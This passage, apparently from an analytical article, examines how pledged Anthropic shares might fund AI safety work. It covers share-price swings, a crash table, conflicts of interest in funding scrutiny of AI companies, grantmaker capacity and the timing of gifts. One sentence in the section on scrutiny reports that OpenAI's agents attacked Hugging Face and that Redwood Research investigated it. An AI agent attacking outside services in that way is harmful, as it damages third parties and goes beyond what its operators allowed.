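The value of the pledge changes with the share price. The shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and reached $128.27 on 4 December. The 40,000 shares were worth $2.95 million at the low point and $5.13 million nine days later. The price could change sharply again in spring, because the biggest release of shares, up to 3 billion, comes by 17 May 2027. The prospectus warns that even the expectation of such sales could push the price down, so many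 employees may get permission to donate when their shares are worth less.

The employee might also change her mind. If the match depends on her gift, charities would then lose all 40,000 shares, not just her 10,000.

Once she can act, she can either give the shares or sell them and give the cash. A Californian with a very high income can owe more than a third of the profit in tax after a sale. Giving the shares directly normally avoids this tax, so a well-advised donor should lose little at this step.

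She may put them in a donor-advised fund, an account that legally belongs to a charity. She gets her tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. These accounts suit busy people who don't want to run a foundation, but American law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Anthropic works with providers of the accounts, including Daffy, whose chief executive, Adam Nash, expects the new donors to give faster than earlier generations did. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also sees reasons for urgency, but told the Associated Press that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

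She then needs to choose causes and find good recipients. If she asks a grantmaker such as Coefficient Giving for help, its investigation can add several months. The research group can start hiring only when it is confident that the money will arrive.

In this invented example, the share price is 30% below the listing price when she makes the gift in June 2027, so the 40,000 shares she promised are worth $2.32 million instead of $3.32 million. She wants a quarter of this, about $581,000, to go to AI safety. Over the next two years she recommends grants for half of that, or about $290,000. By mid-2029, her gift has paid for between seven and fifteen months of one researcher's work, at the $240,000 to $500,000 a year estimated earlier.

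In this example, market losses reduced the money by less than a third, and she gave three quarters of what remained to other causes. An AI safety group estimating how much it will receive should therefore consider donors' interests at least as carefully as the share price.

### What a crash would do

The table shows how much less the promises would be worth if the shares fell 80% from the listing price. The last three share counts are each reported value divided by the share price it was based on.

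| | Shares, in millions | At $83 | At $95 | At $16.60, after an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 | $70.6B | $80.8B | $14.1B |
| Founders' pledge | 1,349 | $112.0B | $128.2B | $22.4B |
| Employees' pledges | 242 | $20.1B | $23.0B | $4.0B |
| Company match | 558 | $46.3B | $53.0B | $9.3B |
| Total | 2,999 | $249.0B | $285.0B | $49.8B |

An 80% fall would be severe, but large falls are common in this industry. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022, and recovered both times.

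Even after such a fall, the promises would be worth far more than the field has ever received. The Public Benefit Fund could give away 4% of its remaining $14.1 billion each year, or $564 million, which is nearly a third of the AI safety total expected for 2026. A crash before the new money arrives would mostly be a disappointment, but one a few years later could be much worse, because research groups might by then have hired hundreds of people because the share price was high.

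The group from the previous section has a reserve of 4.2 months' spending. If 70% of its income came from people who hold AI shares, and they cut their giving by 80%, the group would lose 56% of its income and could keep going for 7.5 months (4.2 ÷ 0.56). That is enough time for an ordinary grant application, but the application can succeed only if another funder has money.

Other funders might not be able to replace lost funding, because several of the field's existing donors also depend on AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company is now spending heavily on AI. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. One bad year for AI shares could reduce every source of income for a group supported by Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the OpenAI Foundation and a dozen Anthropic employees, even though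 those sources seem varied. The FTX collapse hurt grantees most when they all needed replacement money at once, and a fall in AI shares would cause a similar problem with more donors affected.

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, asked in November 2026 what a crash in AI shares would mean for the field. One reply was that money may matter less if shares crash because models have stopped improving. Dangerous systems would then probably arrive later, and researchers would have more time to prepare with smaller budgets. Some donors hold AI shares partly because the shares should be worth most when AI is advancing quickly and safety research is most urgent.

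Tying safety funding to the value of AI companies works only if share prices follow the danger fairly closely. They might not, because prices depend on profits and interest rates as well as on what AI can do. Anthropic could keep improving its models while competition forced it to sell them cheaply. Its shareholders would then lose money, and the risks would remain. Nvidia's share price fell in 2022 until only weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A safety group that lost its funding that autumn would have had to dismiss people just before the field became much busier.

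A crash might also increase the need for outside money. AI companies under pressure to cut costs could reduce their own safety teams, and slower investment in new models wouldn't remove the risks of models already in use.

Selling some shares early would protect charities in all of these cases. If the Public Benefit Fund had sold half its stake at $83 and kept the proceeds in cash, it would have $42.3 billion after an 80% fall instead of $14.1 billion, but it would have missed half of the rise to $126. The fund would have had to sell 425 million shares, about as many as investors traded in two or three days in early December. A gradual sale therefore seems possible. However, trading is often unusually heavy after a listing, and investors might worry if Anthropic appeared to be selling its own shares.

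### Who should pay to examine AI companies?

In August 2026, Redwood Research published its investigation into how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had brought Redwood in, and Coefficient Giving funds Redwood. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies being examined.

Suppose a nonprofit reports a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models, and the company's shares fall by 10%. The Public Benefit Fund would lose about $7 billion at the listing price, and every donor who still held Anthropic shares would have less to give. A donor might therefore hope for a milder report even if they planned to give all the money away, and a research group could recognize this without being threatened.

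Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson quoted in *The New York Times*. This reduces their conflict of interest, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. The couple haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who runs it or whether it has sold any shares.

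Coefficient Giving's connection to Anthropic creates another possible conflict of interest when its grantees examine OpenAI, because bad publicity for OpenAI could help Anthropic, its main competitor. There is no sign that this influenced Redwood's investigation, but OpenAI could use the connection to dismiss an unwelcome report even if it were accurate.

The Public Benefit Fund is a poor source of money for scrutiny of Anthropic, because Anthropic owns it. Mowshowitz notes that the fund's shares carry no votes while it holds them, so it can't use them to challenge the company's management. Anthropic has promised more information about how it will govern the fund. Independent trustees would help, but to support serious criticism of Anthropic, the fund would also need rules that prevent Anthropic's board from closing or redirecting it.

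Gifts from an AI company's employees create a weaker conflict of interest than gifts from the company itself. An engineer who gives to a safety group through a donor-advised fund can't offer it access to unreleased models or withdraw that access. The engineer can also give anonymously, so the group may never learn who gave the money. Some employees want more outside scrutiny of their company and have the technical knowledge to recognise good work. Refusing their money would leave more of the scrutiny to company staff, who have a more direct conflict of interest.

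Anthropic gives employees special shares that carry votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz points out that employees and founders together can overrule the trust that elects most of the company's directors. A large pledge can therefore increase an employee's influence over Anthropic as well as over the charities that examine it.

The best protection is probably to separate the money from the shares before it funds any scrutiny. A donor could sell the shares, put several years' funding in a nonprofit with its own board, and give up any say in which companies the nonprofit examines. The donor would then lose nothing if the findings were bad for Anthropic, and a crash would not reduce the nonprofit's funding, because the money would already be in cash.

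A report on an AI company could disclose how much of the research group's income came from shareholders in that company or its competitors. This wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, but readers could see whether groups with more money from Anthropic shareholders were gentler on Anthropic than other groups that had tested the same models. Governments and donors without large holdings in AI would still be better funders for the most sensitive investigations.

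### How much money the field can use

A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money it can spend well with the people, managers and grantmakers it has. Kumar Garg is president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which connects funders with scientific projects. He warned in November that spending philanthropic money is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

Causes can differ in their capacity to expand. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, needs recipients to have mobile phones, so it has secured investment to build a supply chain for many more phones, at about $15 each. AI safety can't expand this way, because a new research group needs people who can choose good problems and supervise others, and training them may take years.

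Grantmakers are scarce too. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. If they distribute the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, each will handle an average of $31 million to $62 million that year. If another $1.85 billion arrived each year with no new grantmakers, the average would be $62 million to $123 million a year, or about $1.2 million a week at the low end.

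They could manage this by making larger grants, as Coefficient Giving already does. But Hazell notes that grantmakers create opportunities as well as approving applications, for example by looking for people who could found new organisations. Someone under pressure to distribute $100 million a year is likely to spend less time on a promising stranger who needs $200,000.

Coefficient Giving says that its impact is limited mainly by staff time. More donors won't solve this if they all ask the same advisers where to give. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that relationships with philanthropic advisers may be more important than relationships with donors. A few advisers could end up deciding where thousands of donors' money goes, which would recreate much of the field's dependence on Coefficient.

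Berger doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". His prediction will come true only if new donors have advisers who disagree with one another. Some Anthropic employees could also make small grants themselves in areas where they know the researchers, much as Manifund's regrantors do.

### Giving now or later

A donor who waits may have more money to give and learn which research works. Coefficient Giving argues for spending early because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than the same amount in two years. The difference depends mainly on when the research has to be ready.

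Suppose a new group takes 18 months to hire its staff and reach full strength, and its results will be useful only before powerful AI arrives:

| When powerful AI arrives | Months at full strength if funded in January 2027 | Months at full strength if funded in January 2028 | Growth needed to make up for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 18 | 6 | 200% |
| January 2037 | 102 | 90 | 13% |

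If powerful AI arrives in 2030, waiting a year to donate eliminates two thirds of the useful work. The donor's shares would have to triple in value to make up for this, and the group would also need to find three times as many good researchers. If powerful AI arrives in 2037, a 13% return would be enough, and many owners of Anthropic shares probably expect more than that. Two donors who agree about the value of a project could therefore make opposite choices if they disagree about how quickly AI will develop.

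More donors may arrive later, which is another reason to give now, since the best opportunities may be easier to fund in 2028 than in 2027. Giving early also limits the damage a crash could do, because a fall in share prices can't undo finished research. But a grant that doubles a group's payroll for two years leaves it more vulnerable to a crash in the third. An early donor who is worried about a crash would do better to pay for three or four years in advance, even if that means supporting fewer people.

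This argument for speed assumes there are good projects to fund. Coefficient's grantmakers were surprised by how few they could find in 2024, and Coefficient still expects to reject many good proposals because others are more important. A donor who can't find a good project shouldn't fund a bad one just because time is short. But waiting won't create better projects, so some of the early money should go to training researchers, recruiting grantmakers and helping founders develop their plans.

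Leicht worries about where the money will go in Washington. Only a handful of advocacy organisations there work on AI safety policy, and most of them are betting that delaying a federal deal will eventually produce stronger laws. New donors who disagree with this strategy may find few other groups to support. They could give the existing groups more than those groups can use well, or give nothing.

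Too much money can also make an issue harder to discuss. Leicht says conspicuous spending by the AI industry has already made some candidates avoid talking about AI. He wants donors to support organisations with different strategies and connections to both parties, and to start before most of the money arrives. He liked the federal bill that the existing groups opposed, so he has a reason to want competitors for them. But even someone who supports those groups' strategy should worry about relying on it entirely, because a single political mistake could then damage the whole field.

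Most of the promised Anthropic money can't directly cause this political problem. The Public Benefit Fund has ruled out lobbying and political donations, and US charities can't support candidates. The political money would have to come from what employees keep for themselves, and they have already begun selling shares.

A new donor with $50 million and little time can safely give it to Redwood, Epoch or Resolution, because other funders have already vetted them. If hundreds of donors do this, a few groups will grow very quickly while researchers with different ideas still struggle to get their first grant. Donors could reduce this imbalance by setting aside a fixed share of their giving, perhaps a tenth, for groups that have never received money from a large funder.
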